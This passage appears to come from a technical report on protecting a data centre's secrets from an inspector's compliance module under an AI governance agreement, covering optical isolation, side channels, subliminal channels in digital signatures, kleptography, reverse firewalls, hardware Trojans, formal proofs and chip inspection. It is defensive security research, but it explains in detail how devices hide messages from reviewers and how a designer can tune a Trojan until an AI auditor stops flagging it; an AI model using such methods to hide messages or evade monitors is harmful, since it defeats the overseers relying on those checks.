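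Suppose the processor has just hashed a group of 100 packets (the small blocks in which networks carry data). It sends the 256-bit result as pulses of light along a fibre reserved for hashes.

The fibre leads to an optical splitter, a passive part with no electronics or software that copies the light so that a second party sees the same signal. Manufacturers make one common type by melting two fibres together and stretching them until light passes from one into the other. The host compares the hash in its copy with one it computes from its own record of the traffic. This exposes a false hash, or any extra data sent with a true one.

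A copy alone is not enough protection, because the host may discover a leak only after the original has reached the inspector. The host's receiver also detects only what its designers built it to detect. If it registers only whether the light is on or off, it will miss a message hidden in the light's polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates) or in small shifts in the timing of the pulses.

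The original signal therefore goes through a re-timer that belongs to the host. A sensor converts the pulses into electrical bits, a memory holds them, and the host's own laser sends them out again at the next scheduled moment. Only the bits get past the sensor, so anything the hash processor encoded in the colour, brightness or polarisation of its light is lost, and the fixed schedule removes any information carried by its timing. The host can also program the re-timer to hold each hash until the host has finished its own calculation, so that it can block a false hash before anyone outside sees it.

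The re-timer is the host's equipment, so the host could use it to replace one hash with another. To detect this, a second splitter after the re-timer sends a copy of the output back to the hash processor, which compares it with the hash it sent. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the host from using its branch of a splitter to disturb the inspector's. However, if the processor finds a mismatch, it has to report it over the same line, which the host can cut. The inspector would therefore have to take an interruption as seriously as a mismatch, but a malicious processor could cause interruptions on purpose.

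None of these stages protects the host if the inspector can work out the contents from a correct hash. AI services often send users one token at a time, and a model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. That is enough to find any sequence of up to three tokens, or about seven if only a thousand tokens could plausibly come next at each step. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together, and they consider the problem solved at 100 packets per hash. Unpredictable details in the wrapper, such as exact times, also prevent guessing.

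The host also has to watch the line that carries its ordinary traffic. The device rewrites certain free fields in each packet, such as the starting sequence numbers of connections, so that the host cannot hide messages in them. If one party chose the new values alone, it could use them to hide a message that anyone along the route could read. The two parties therefore generate the values jointly, and both use splitters to check that the device has inserted the right ones.

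The complete device has not been built. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The separate parts are more developed. Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of devices built on reconfigurable chips to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packet fields at 100 billion bits per second. But the exchange does not need its devices to protect secrets from their manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues call for a hardware demonstration and for security specialists to try to defeat it.

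### Paths that avoid the cable

Controlling the fibre perfectly doesn't help if the module contains a radio. Cankaya and colleagues assume that their device is the only way for data to leave the building, and leave others to ensure this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other routes, including radio, power cables, sound, cooling water and people carrying storage devices. MIRI wrote it for an inspector worried about a cheating host, but a host can use many of the same defences against a module. The host's space is also easier to protect, because a module might fill part of one rack, while MIRI's example encloses eight racks.

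Sheet metal stops most radio signals. At 800 megahertz, a millimetre of steel blocks so much of the signal that the openings for air and cables matter far more than the walls. MIRI suggests running the air and cables through channels with at least two right-angled bends. For power cables, manufacturers sell filters tested against classified American standards, but these still let through slow signals, which MIRI would mask with added noise. Air gaps and soft mountings block vibration. MIRI estimates that materials for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, less than 1% of the price of the AI hardware inside. These figures come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

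The host also needs much stronger protection than MIRI's inspector does. The most information that a signal can carry through noise is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second,

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. MIRI accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow for most secret AI work but would give away a key in a fraction of a second. With a range of one gigahertz, keeping *C* below 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels. Keeping it below one bit a day requires a signal about 125 trillion times weaker, or 141 decibels. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies. To reach the stricter limit, the host would have to make up the remaining 41 decibels through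 distance, added noise or the weakness of the transmitter itself.

MIRI leaves out magnetic signals because they are slow. In experiments it cites, such signals passed through metal shielding at 5 to 100 bits per second, in one case across 1.5 metres. At those speeds a key would leak within a minute, so the host should keep visitors and their equipment several metres from a working module.

The chips need shielding as well as the module. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that a team led by Han Jun of KAIST, a South Korean university, used an antenna to pick up faint radio emissions from a working AI chip. From these emissions, the team reconstructed the layer structure of the model on the chip with up to 97.6% accuracy, even through a wall. The equipment fits in a 20-litre backpack, so an inspector could carry it past the racks.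 A malicious module could also contain a similar receiver and collect data that it doesn't get through its approved connections. Metal between the module and the racks would protect against both a hidden receiver and a hidden transmitter.

People can carry out far more data than any of these signals can. A storage card the size of a fingernail can hold two terabytes, enough for the whole model. Escorts help only if they also control what visitors bring in and take out. The host could supply the inspectors' tools and keep them afterwards, along with any part that the inspectors replace. The warhead inspection rule that a used instrument stays with the host also applies to the module, even when it needs repair.

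MIRI, by contrast, suggests taking randomly chosen equipment apart, and notes that an inspecting agency that could take hardware home would have practically unlimited time to search it. As a compromise, the parties could dismantle used modules together in a closed room on the host's site and destroy the pieces there. The inspector could use only the microscopes and X-ray machines that the host allowed into the room, and would have to leave them behind.

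## Hidden messages inside permitted outputs

The host's re-timer removes everything from the outgoing signal except the bits, but the module still determines some of those bits. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered that a device can hide a message in bits it controls even when the host reads everything the device sends.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the case that led Simmons to the idea. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan involved 100 missiles, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). Trucks would drive constantly between the silos, carrying either a missile or a dummy load. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile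 was present and report "missile" or "no missile". The reports needed digital signatures so that the Soviet Union could confirm they were genuine and the United States could not forge them. A Soviet-built cryptographic module inside the unit would authenticate them.

The danger was that the signature might also reveal the silo's location. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. An attacker who knew where the missiles were would need to destroy only 100 silos instead of all 1,000. The earliest hidden channels carried only a couple of bits per message, but five two-bit reports would identify a silo if its missile wasn't moved in the meantime. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues likewise conclude in *The Newton Channel* that a few bits per signature could have revealed a sensor's position over time and helped the other side plan a first strike.

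Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. ScienceBlogs reports that the US National Security Agency accepted that Simmons's attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States abandoned the scheme because of its cost. Some of the story is uncertain. Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and a reader of the blog doubts that the treaty it names limited Minuteman missiles in this way.

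The work was still secret in 1983, when Simmons published the idea as a puzzle about two prisoners who exchange messages in full view of a warden. *On the limits of steganography* describes the puzzle as a ruse to interest academics in treaty verification.

### Several valid messages for one fact

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how hidden information can get past the host's natural defence, which is to read each message before forwarding it. In the treaty systems the paper describes, a device encrypts its data together with a pattern the receiver expects, such as 16 zeros after 48 bits of data. The host has the decryption key but not the encryption key, so it can read messages but has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of forging one by guessing.

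The designer could secretly build the cipher with two encryption keys, so that every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The device then sends one form to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. Because the host assumes that each message has only one encrypted form, it decrypts whichever form it receives, finds the message it agreed to, and lets it through.

If a device can choose among *N* valid outputs for the same fact, its choice can carry log₂ *N* bits. Reading the output more carefully doesn't help, because the hidden message doesn't affect what the output means. In a warhead-monitoring design by Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), the monitoring equipment sends signed data to the host, which reviews the data before forwarding them to the inspector. The host could catch an unapproved measurement during this review, but it would miss a message hidden in the signature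 if the signature could take more than one valid form.

### What a signed "yes" can carry

Suppose the module in the running example signs its daily "yes" with ECDSA, a common signature scheme derived from the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard of 1994. A typical ECDSA signature is 512 bits long and consists of two 256-bit numbers, *r* and *s*. The module picks a new random number *k*, computes *r* from *k* by a public formula, and then computes

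*s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k* mod *q*.

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *x* is the module's secret signing key, and *q* is a public prime close to 2²⁵⁶. "Mod *q*" means the arithmetic wraps around at *q*, as hours do on a clock. Almost any *k* gives a valid signature, so there are about 2²⁵⁶ ways to sign the same "yes". The choice among them can carry nearly 256 bits.

A malicious module could simply use the host's 256-bit encryption key as *k*. Anyone who knows *x* can rearrange the formula to

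*k* = (*h* + *xr*)/*s* mod *q*

and read the key. It leaves in a single answer, whereas a plain yes or no would take 256 days to leak it. Nobody without *x* can tell the signature from an ordinary one. Simmons demonstrated this technique with ElGamal signatures, the forerunner of DSA.

The hidden reader must know the sender's signing key and can therefore forge the sender's signatures. Simmons's *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* treats this as a flaw in the technique, but it gives the host little protection because the module's maker and the hidden reader may both work for the inspector, and the maker could install a signing key it already knows. The inspector's agents could also use that key to sign a false "no" and accuse the host of a violation.

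A module whose signing key nobody else knows can still send shorter messages by trying one *k* after another until *r* ends in the bits to be sent. Anderson and colleagues calculate that hiding ten bits takes about a thousand tries, and each extra bit doubles the work. The module can search in advance because *r* does not depend on the message. At 12,500 tries a second, it could make about a billion tries between daily answers, enough to hide 30 bits in each, which would leak the host's key in nine days. Simmons also found a version in which the receiver does most of the computation, according to a preprint excerpted in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993).

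The public constants of a signature scheme can create another channel. ElGamal signatures use arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. If *p* − 1 has a factor *m* that is a product of small primes, anyone can work out from a signature the remainder when its secret number *k* is divided by *m*. To send the message *c*, a device therefore sets *k* = *c* + *k*₀*m*, with *k*₀ chosen at random. Anderson and colleagues found that an ElGamal signature using a prime suggested in the DSA standard could broadcast somewhat more than 160 bits in this way.

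DSA itself avoids this channel, and the four cryptographers conclude that its design minimises what a signature can hide. Simmons had called DSA the most hospitable setting yet found for hidden messages. The disagreement matters less to the host than it seems to, because anyone who knows the signing key can still recover all of *k* from a DSA signature.

Kleptography, a field dating from the 1990s, is the study of devices that leak secrets to their designers through outputs that look normal to everyone else. The device contains only the designer's public key, so a host that takes it apart may discover the trick but can't read what has leaked. One kleptographic attack on the original DSA leaks the signing key in two consecutive signatures, along with 160 bits of the attacker's choice.

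Later work studies algorithm-substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces a correct encryption or signing program with one whose outputs pass every practical test. The replacement can try random numbers until the output contains the bits the attacker wants to leak, which works against almost any scheme with enough randomness. The host therefore gains little by switching from one randomised scheme to another, and has to prevent the module from choosing its own random numbers.

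### Outputs with one valid form

The most direct defence is to allow only one bit string for each fact. The host can then compute that string itself and block any output that differs, as it already does with hashes.

A compliance answer should likewise have a fixed length and order, with no optional fields and nothing that the host cannot predict. Cankaya and colleagues list precise timestamps, random numbers, chip temperatures, fan speeds and power readings among the data that nobody can verify afterwards. If each answer included a temperature to a hundredth of a degree, the two decimal places alone could carry 6.6 bits.

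The host cannot recompute a signature, because it must not have the signing key. A unique signature scheme solves this problem because only one signature for each message passes the public test. If the module's signature passes, the host knows the module had no other valid signature to choose from.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can work this way. The module's public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*. To sign a message with hash *h*, the module finds the number *s* between 0 and *n* for which

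*s*ᵉ = *h* mod *n*.

With a properly made key, there is only one such *s*. BLS, a newer scheme that uses elliptic curves, has the same property and can produce 384-bit signatures.

The parties have to choose the exact signature scheme carefully. RSA-PSS, a common form of RSA, mixes a random number into every signature, and anyone with the public key can read that number back. Ed25519, another popular scheme, has the signer compute *k* from the message and a secret, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same message. But the host cannot check that the module followed this rule, because a signature made with a different *k* passes the same test. A deterministic scheme can therefore still let a dishonest device choose among several valid signatures.

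Secret-key authentication is a poor substitute for unique signatures. The device and the inspector share a key that the host must not have when the message is sent, because the host could use it to forge messages. Simmons notes that the host has to trust the device until after the exchange, when the host receives the key and can check each message. By then, any hidden message has already reached the inspector.

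The module can also hide a message in its public key when it first announces the key. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, considers this a small risk because the key stays the same afterwards. The host can reduce the risk further by having the module generate its key after both parties have sealed the module but before anyone connects it to confidential data, so that it has no secrets to reveal yet. The host should then refuse any change of key, because a new 3,072-bit RSA key could contain several copies of the host's encryption key.

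A badly formed public key could also allow several valid signatures for the same message. In Desmedt's protocol, the host demands a mathematical proof that the key has the right form, and needs to check it only once. With RSA, the parties can instead make *e* a prime larger than *n*, which rules out a second signature for practically any message, whatever *n* is. This makes signatures slower to check, but the delay hardly matters for one answer a day.

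With these precautions, a compliant host can predict the whole message, because it knows the date, the format and the correct answer, and only one signature is valid for that message. Its re-timer can block everything except a correctly signed "yes", provided the parties treat a "no" and silence as the same result. A malicious module can then only send the expected message or withhold it, so each scheduled answer can leak at most one bit, compared with about 257 under ECDSA. Desmedt finds that a sender in his protocol can also convey one bit by making it halt, but he does not count this bit as subliminal because the host notices the interruption.

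### Random numbers made jointly

Some outputs have to be unpredictable. If a data centre numbered its network connections by a fixed rule, for example, attackers could guess the next number and hijack a connection. Cankaya and colleagues generate such values with the same commit-and-reveal coin flips that can pick the audit samples. The parties prepare the values in bulk so that no packet has to wait, and use them in strict order so that nobody can pick a convenient value from the list.

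An ordinary coin flip is unsuitable for signatures, because both parties learn the result. A host that knew *k* could compute the module's signing key as

*x* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *q*

and sign its own answers. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives a protocol for DSA that avoids this. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *p*:

1. The module picks a secret number *k*₁ and sends the host *u* = *g*^*k*₁ mod *p*. The host can't feasibly work out *k*₁ from *u*.
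2. The host picks a number *k*₂ and sends it to the module.
3. The module signs its answer using *k* = *k*₁*k*₂ mod (*p* − 1).
4. The host checks that (*u*^*k*₂ mod *p*) mod *q* equals *r*.

If the numbers match, the module used the joint *k*, which it could not control because it had to commit to *k*₁ first. The host never learns *k* itself.

In this protocol, however, the host sees *u* before choosing *k*₂, so it can try different values of *k*₂ until *r* ends in bits of its own choice. Simmons called this the "Cuckoo's Channel", because the host plants its message in someone else's signature. This does not endanger the host's secrets, but an inspector could reasonably object to it. The host can prevent this by committing to *k*₂ before it sees *u* and revealing *k*₂ afterwards.

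The extra commitment creates a risk, because a module that could read *k*₂ from it could choose *k*₁ to hide a message in the output. Desmedt finds that his own protocol also depends on its commitment, since breaking it would let the inspector send hidden messages. If the roles are reversed, breaking it would let the host impersonate the sender. A commitment made with a well-tested hash and a long random number should withstand either attack.

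The module could also leak data by reporting false faults. Once it has *k*₂, it can calculate what *r* will be and report a fault unless *r* encodes the bits to be leaked. If every fault led to new numbers, the module could hide three bits by reporting about seven faults. The host should therefore require the module to retry a failed attempt with the same two numbers.

With ECDSA, one spare bit remains even then, because *s* and *q* − *s* are both valid with the same *r*. The host can remove this choice by always forwarding the smaller of the two. Desmedt's signatures also have two forms that differ only in sign, and his host picks one at random.

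Generating the random numbers jointly works, but each signature then requires several messages and checks. *Applied Cryptography* notes that a record of the exchange cannot prove to a third party that the signature is free of hidden messages. A unique signature scheme would be better for a module that gives one answer a day. The joint method is mainly useful when the parties must use existing security chips that support only DSA or ECDSA.

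### Reverse firewalls

A cryptographic reverse firewall is a machine that sits between a suspect device and the outside world. It replaces the randomness in each outgoing message without changing the message's meaning, and it needs no secret keys.

Suppose the module encrypts a report *m* for the inspector using ElGamal encryption. The inspector's public key is *y*. The module picks a random number *t* and sends the pair

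(*g*ᵗ, *m* · *y*ᵗ),

calculated modulo *p*. The host's firewall picks its own random number *v*, multiplies the first part by *g*ᵛ and the second by *y*ᵛ, and sends on

(*g*ᵗ⁺ᵛ, *m* · *y*ᵗ⁺ᵛ).

The inspector decrypts this to the same report *m*, but any message that the module hid in its choice of *t* is gone. However, the firewall can't read *m*, which could itself be the host's key. A reverse firewall therefore makes encrypted reports safer only if the host has some other way to confirm what they contain.

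Desmedt developed an early version of this idea for observation posts that rival states would place on each other's territory. The host acts as an "active warden", who alters messages as well as reading them. To prove that a message is genuine, the device has to answer random questions from the inspector:

1. The device sends a number built from a random value of its own.
2. The host multiplies it by a number built from the host's random value and forwards the product.
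3. The inspector sends a random question.
4. The device answers, and the host checks the answer, works its own random value into it and passes it on.

The inspector can still confirm that the device gave the answer, but the device's original random value is gone. The host cannot forge an answer, because it lacks the device's secret key. The questions could also carry hidden instructions to the device, so the host mixes random bits into them too.

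The inspector has to take part at the time. The proof loses its validity once the inspector has checked it, so the inspector couldn't use it later to show an ally that the host had broken the agreement. Desmedt offers a signature version without this drawback but calls it less practical.

Reverse firewalls also work only with messages that have a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody can re-randomise an ECDSA signature without the signing key, except by swapping *s* for *q* − *s*, and changing a hash makes it useless as a commitment. A firewall for the governance module would therefore mostly check that each output is the only valid one.

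### Who should choose the salt

Recomputing a hash stops the module from hiding a message in it, but a correct hash may still reveal something about the data. Suppose everything in the file that starts a training run is public except one setting, which has a thousand plausible values. The inspector can hash all thousand versions and see which one matches. The inspector could also hash a published AI model and confirm that the host had loaded it.

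Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing many packets together. This works for users' conversations, where every packet adds uncertainty, but a longer file is no safer if the inspector already knows everything in it except the secret part. They also warn that future data formats might omit the exact timestamps that now make guessing harder.

The usual remedy is a salt, the long random number that already protects the host's commitments to its models from guessing. If *a* is a 256-bit salt and *d* is the data, the commitment might be

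*c* = *H*(*a*, *H*(*d*)),

where *H* is the hash formula.

If the module chooses the salt, however, it can try one salt after another until *c* begins with the bits it wants to send. At about eight million tries a second, a module that sends one commitment a second could hide 23 bits in each and leak the host's key in 12 seconds. Recomputation would not expose this, because the commitment is correct for the salt the module used. The module might also take its salts from a list the inspector already has, which would let the inspector test guesses as easily as before.

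The host should therefore choose the salt, since the salt exists to protect its data. The inspector may worry that the host could later pass off different data as the original. To do so, the host would have to find a second combination of salt and data with the same hash, which is infeasible even when it can pick the salt freely. The inspector needs four assurances:

- The hash formula is sound.
- The salt has a fixed length. In a format that simply joined the salt to the data, the host could otherwise move the boundary between them, because a salt of 12 followed by data of 345 reads the same as a salt of 123 followed by data of 45.
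- The module hashes the real traffic and accepts nothing but the salt from the host.
- A lost salt counts as a failed audit, so that the host cannot "lose" the salts for traffic it would prefer not to show.

A free choice of salt would still let the host hide messages of its own in the commitments, for anyone outside who could see them. The parties can prevent nearly all of this by fixing every salt in advance:

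1. Each day, before any traffic flows, the host picks a random 256-bit seed. It gives the seed to the module and sends the inspector a hash of it.
2. For each slice of traffic, the module computes the salt by hashing the seed with the slice's number.
3. The module computes the commitment, and the host recomputes it before releasing it.
4. In an audit, the host gives the seed and the chosen slices to the auditing machines, which check the seed against the hash from that morning.

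Once the day begins, neither party can choose the salts, and each slice has only one valid commitment. The host could still try different seeds to shape the morning's hash, but that is one hash a day instead of 86,400. Using a new seed every day also limits the damage if an auditing machine leaks one, because the inspector could then test guesses only about that day's traffic.

Simmons proposes a similar division in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, linking separate authentication systems so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Here the host trusts the salts because it chose the seed, and the inspector trusts the commitments because its own processor hashed the traffic.

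## Whether inspection can rule out a covert channel

The host would not need many of these safeguards if it could confirm by inspection that the module contains no hidden function. Specialists in warhead inspection have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, but they have no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) reviews the systems that laboratories have built and calls trapdoors hidden from the inspector and side channels unknown to the host "serious obstacles" to adopting any of them. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) attributes the deadlock to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the secret data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and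 an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that current techniques still cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a digital chip.

This pessimism rests on three premises. A design can contain a function that its readers fail to notice. A factory can make a chip that differs from the design. A chip that matches an honest design can still give off physical signals that the design doesn't specify. A spy needs only one of these possibilities, so the host has to rule out all three to prove that a module has no covert channel.

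### Functions hidden in the design

A hardware Trojan is a hidden change to a circuit that makes a chip do something its user did not agree to. Many Trojans stay dormant until a trigger activates them. Suppose the module's designer adds a circuit that starts leaking the host's key once a certain 128-bit number appears in the traffic. The inspector's agents could send that number in an ordinary request to the host's AI service. A host that tested a billion numbers a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding the right one.

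Testing alone will not find a well-chosen trigger, so the host has to study the design. Software can help by flagging parts of a circuit that almost never affect the output, which is typical of a dormant Trojan. But a careful designer can spread the trigger over many small steps so that no single part looks unusual.

A simple design is easier to study, but builders of information barriers seldom managed to keep theirs simple. Kütt and Glaser note that one American system ran Windows XP Embedded. Chip designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes a specialist named Oberg who says there is little transparency about how secure those blocks are.

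A published design at least lets the host check it with its own experts and tools. Besides OpenTitan, Gloria Z lists Caliptra and Tropic Square as established projects of this kind. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading a guarantee processor's circuits throughout an AI chip would make outside audits difficult. They suggest keeping the circuits in dedicated blocks whose design the manufacturer can publish. A module in its own box avoids this problem because nothing in it has to be a trade secret.

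### Proofs of information flow

Even experts can overlook a trick in a published design, so the host may want a mathematical proof that the design leaks nothing. Let *d* be a day's traffic and *C*(*d*) the correct compliance answer. Let *O*(*d*) be everything the module puts on its outgoing wires that day, including the time of each signal. If the module starts every day in the same state, it reveals nothing beyond the answer as long as, for every pair *d*₁ and *d*₂,

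*C*(*d*₁) = *C*(*d*₂) implies *O*(*d*₁) = *O*(*d*₂).

If the module gives the same answer on two days, the traffic on its wires must be identical on both days. A proof of this property covers all possible traffic, including a trigger that testing would miss even at a billion tests a second.

Murray and colleagues proved a related property of seL4, a kernel (the core program that divides a computer among all the others), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013). They proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, when correctly configured, keep programs from passing data to each other except where the configuration allows it. The proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and some low-level assembly code are correct, and it does not cover timing. A module could use such a kernel to separate the program that reads the traffic from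 the program that sends the answer, but the first program might still signal to the second by slowing down the memory they share.

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) included the hardware in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*. Their framework, Knox, is for hardware security modules, small devices that hold secret keys and perform a few operations with them. A proof in Knox works roughly as follows:

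1. The developer writes a short specification of the operations and what each may reveal.
2. The developer describes an emulator, an imaginary program that can use those operations but has no access to the secrets.
3. The proof shows that the emulator could reproduce every signal on the device's wires, clock tick by clock tick.

Signals that a program can produce without access to the secrets cannot reveal them, even through their timing. The team verified three devices, including a one-time login code generator with 2,950 lines of hardware code and 360 lines of software.

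A later framework, Parfait, handles larger devices by dividing the proof into layers. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) uses it to verify a device that signs certificates with ECDSA, the signature scheme whose random numbers can hide a message. The device has 13,500 lines of hardware code and 2,300 lines of software. The proof shows that it leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows, and a host could read that specification in an afternoon.

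Both frameworks cover only the digital circuit. Their proofs do not cover power draw or radio emission, or show that the manufactured circuit matches the one they describe. The devices are also far simpler than a module that has to recompute AI workloads. A proof may be more practical for the part of the module that controls the output, because it only has to hold one answer until the agreed time and release it in a fixed format.

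Proofs can also contain mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a library of formally verified encryption code, during a public dispute with its developers. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, so the code could match the specification and still be wrong. The third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

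Virgil Gligor of Carnegie Mellon University objects more generally in Research Features that a security proof usually rests on unproven assumptions and holds only if they are true. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating every protection as provisional and repeatedly looking for an attack that succeeds despite it, then repairing both the system and the protection. This helps a host less than it helps a software company that can tolerate an occasional breach, because repairing the module does not bring back a leaked secret.

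### AI as prover and auditor

AI may make such proofs and audits much cheaper. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, notes that Cadence, which makes chip-design software, announced in June 2026 what it called the industry's first fully autonomous virtual engineer. Cadence gave checking a chip's design code as an example of its work.

The host does not have to trust an AI system that writes a formal proof, because a small, well-studied program can check every step. The host only needs to understand the specification and the assumptions, and to trust the checker. An AI review that finds nothing suspicious in a design is much weaker evidence, because a Trojan's designer can run the same AI system on successive drafts until it no longer flags the Trojan. The host could make this harder by using several different auditing models and keeping them secret.

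Even a good proof or audit covers only the design code, so the host still has to check that the chip matches that code. Baker and colleagues list this check, which would compare a scan of the chip's layout with the code, as an open research problem.

### Chips that differ from their design

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows that a dishonest factory can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 by changing the dopants in a few transistors, without adding or moving any transistors or wires. Dopants are impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity.

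Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128 unpredictable bits, but the altered version produced only 32. Someone who knew about the change could find a key made from its output by trying about four billion possibilities, which a modern computer can do quickly. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests. They worked with designs and simulations and did not manufacture the altered chip.

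Yang, Hicks and colleagues manufactured a Trojan, described in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016). It contains a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge each time a particular wire in the processor switches. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely, so the charge drains away. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills, which gives that program full control of the processor. The Trojan worked in the finished chip, and none of the team's test programs set it off.

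A factory or a shipper could also replace the whole chip inside its package. Cankaya and colleagues note that software updates cannot repair a swapped chip, altered dopants or a malicious licensed design block once the hardware is in service. Moving production to a friendly country does not remove the risk. Hicks, a researcher, told Semiconductor Engineering that domestic factories can have spies too, and that their staff can be pressured.

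### Looking inside the chip

Specialists compare a chip with its design by reverse engineering it from the outside in. A supply-chain study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, Cyberagentur (2026), divides this process into analysis of the circuit board, the chip and the chip's layout.

The best public test of the last stage is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team could not alter the finished chips, so it made ten small changes to each chip's design file. The other team opened the chips, photographed them with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to find places where the images differed from the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

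The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small groups of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. At that rate, a chip with a hundred million cells would produce about 33,000 false alarms for people or other software to resolve. The parties can make inspection easier by building the module from older, coarser chips. Kütt and Glaser's 6502 processor is an extreme case, since enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs.

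The comparison assumes that the design file can be trusted, and it looks for visible changes to the layout. Finding altered dopants takes a different technique. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors. They could tell differently doped regions apart under an electron microscope, contrary to what Becker's team had assumed. They needed up to 16 times as many images for that layer as for a layer of wiring.

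Stripping a chip destroys it, so the host can do this only to modules that it will never install. Infrared imaging partly avoids this problem, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang photographs working chips through their backs with a lightly modified digital camera. The images are too coarse to show single transistors, but they can expose a swapped chip or a large extra circuit in the unit that the host is about to use. Huang proposes adding electronic self-tests to check the fine structure. The images would rule out an extra circuit large enough to fake the test results.

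Kowitt and colleagues avoid chips of this complexity. Their radiation instrument has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray, test on a bench or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the detector's raw signals, so the host can focus its inspection on those. In a trial, the instrument distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium while counting neutrons in only two agreed time windows.

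The team acknowledges that someone could still swap or alter a part during manufacture or shipping, and has not yet worked out a certification procedure. The detector, its power supply and the cables also need checking. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) go further and replace trusted electronics with passive sensors, arguing that people can manipulate hardware even below the transistor level.

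A circuit of 500 parts could not analyse AI traffic, but it might be enough for the final gate between the module and the outgoing line, because that gate needs to pass only one bit a day.

### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose user decides, after buying it, how its many small logic blocks connect. This makes a Trojan harder to target, because the manufacturer does not know which block will hold a key, and the host can ask for a different random arrangement in every module. The parties can also supply the chip and its settings separately, as with the reprogrammable barrier of Brotz and colleagues.

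A factory could put a Trojan in the parts of an FPGA that stay in the same place whatever the user does, such as the input and output circuits and the circuit that loads the user's design. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods reported that a secret key unlocked undocumented access to the ProASIC3, a widely used FPGA. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature that would bypass the user's security and said it disabled its internal test facility in shipped chips. For a host, a forgotten test function is as dangerous as a deliberate backdoor if a rival finds the key.

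The host also has to trust the software that translates a design into settings for the chip. The host can reduce this risk by repeating the translation with independent tools, where they exist, and checking that the results behave the same way.

### Signals the design never mentions

Becker's team also altered a circuit designed to keep its power draw from revealing the data inside. After the dopant change, the circuit still computed correct results, but its power draw revealed the secret key. A proof about the digital design would have remained valid, because such proofs do not describe power draw.

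The host can search for such signals with meters and antennas, but a designer can hide them below the noise. Suppose the module raises and lowers its power draw in a secret pattern, and each change is a thousandth of the size of the random noise. A spy who knows the pattern multiplies each reading by the matching +1 or −1 and adds up the results. After *N* readings, the signal has grown in proportion to *N* but the noise only in proportion to √*N*, so the ratio between them is

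√*N* / 1,000.

Ten million readings bring the ratio to about 3, which is enough to read one bit fairly reliably. At a million readings a second, reading each bit takes ten seconds, and reading the host's 256-bit key takes 43 minutes.

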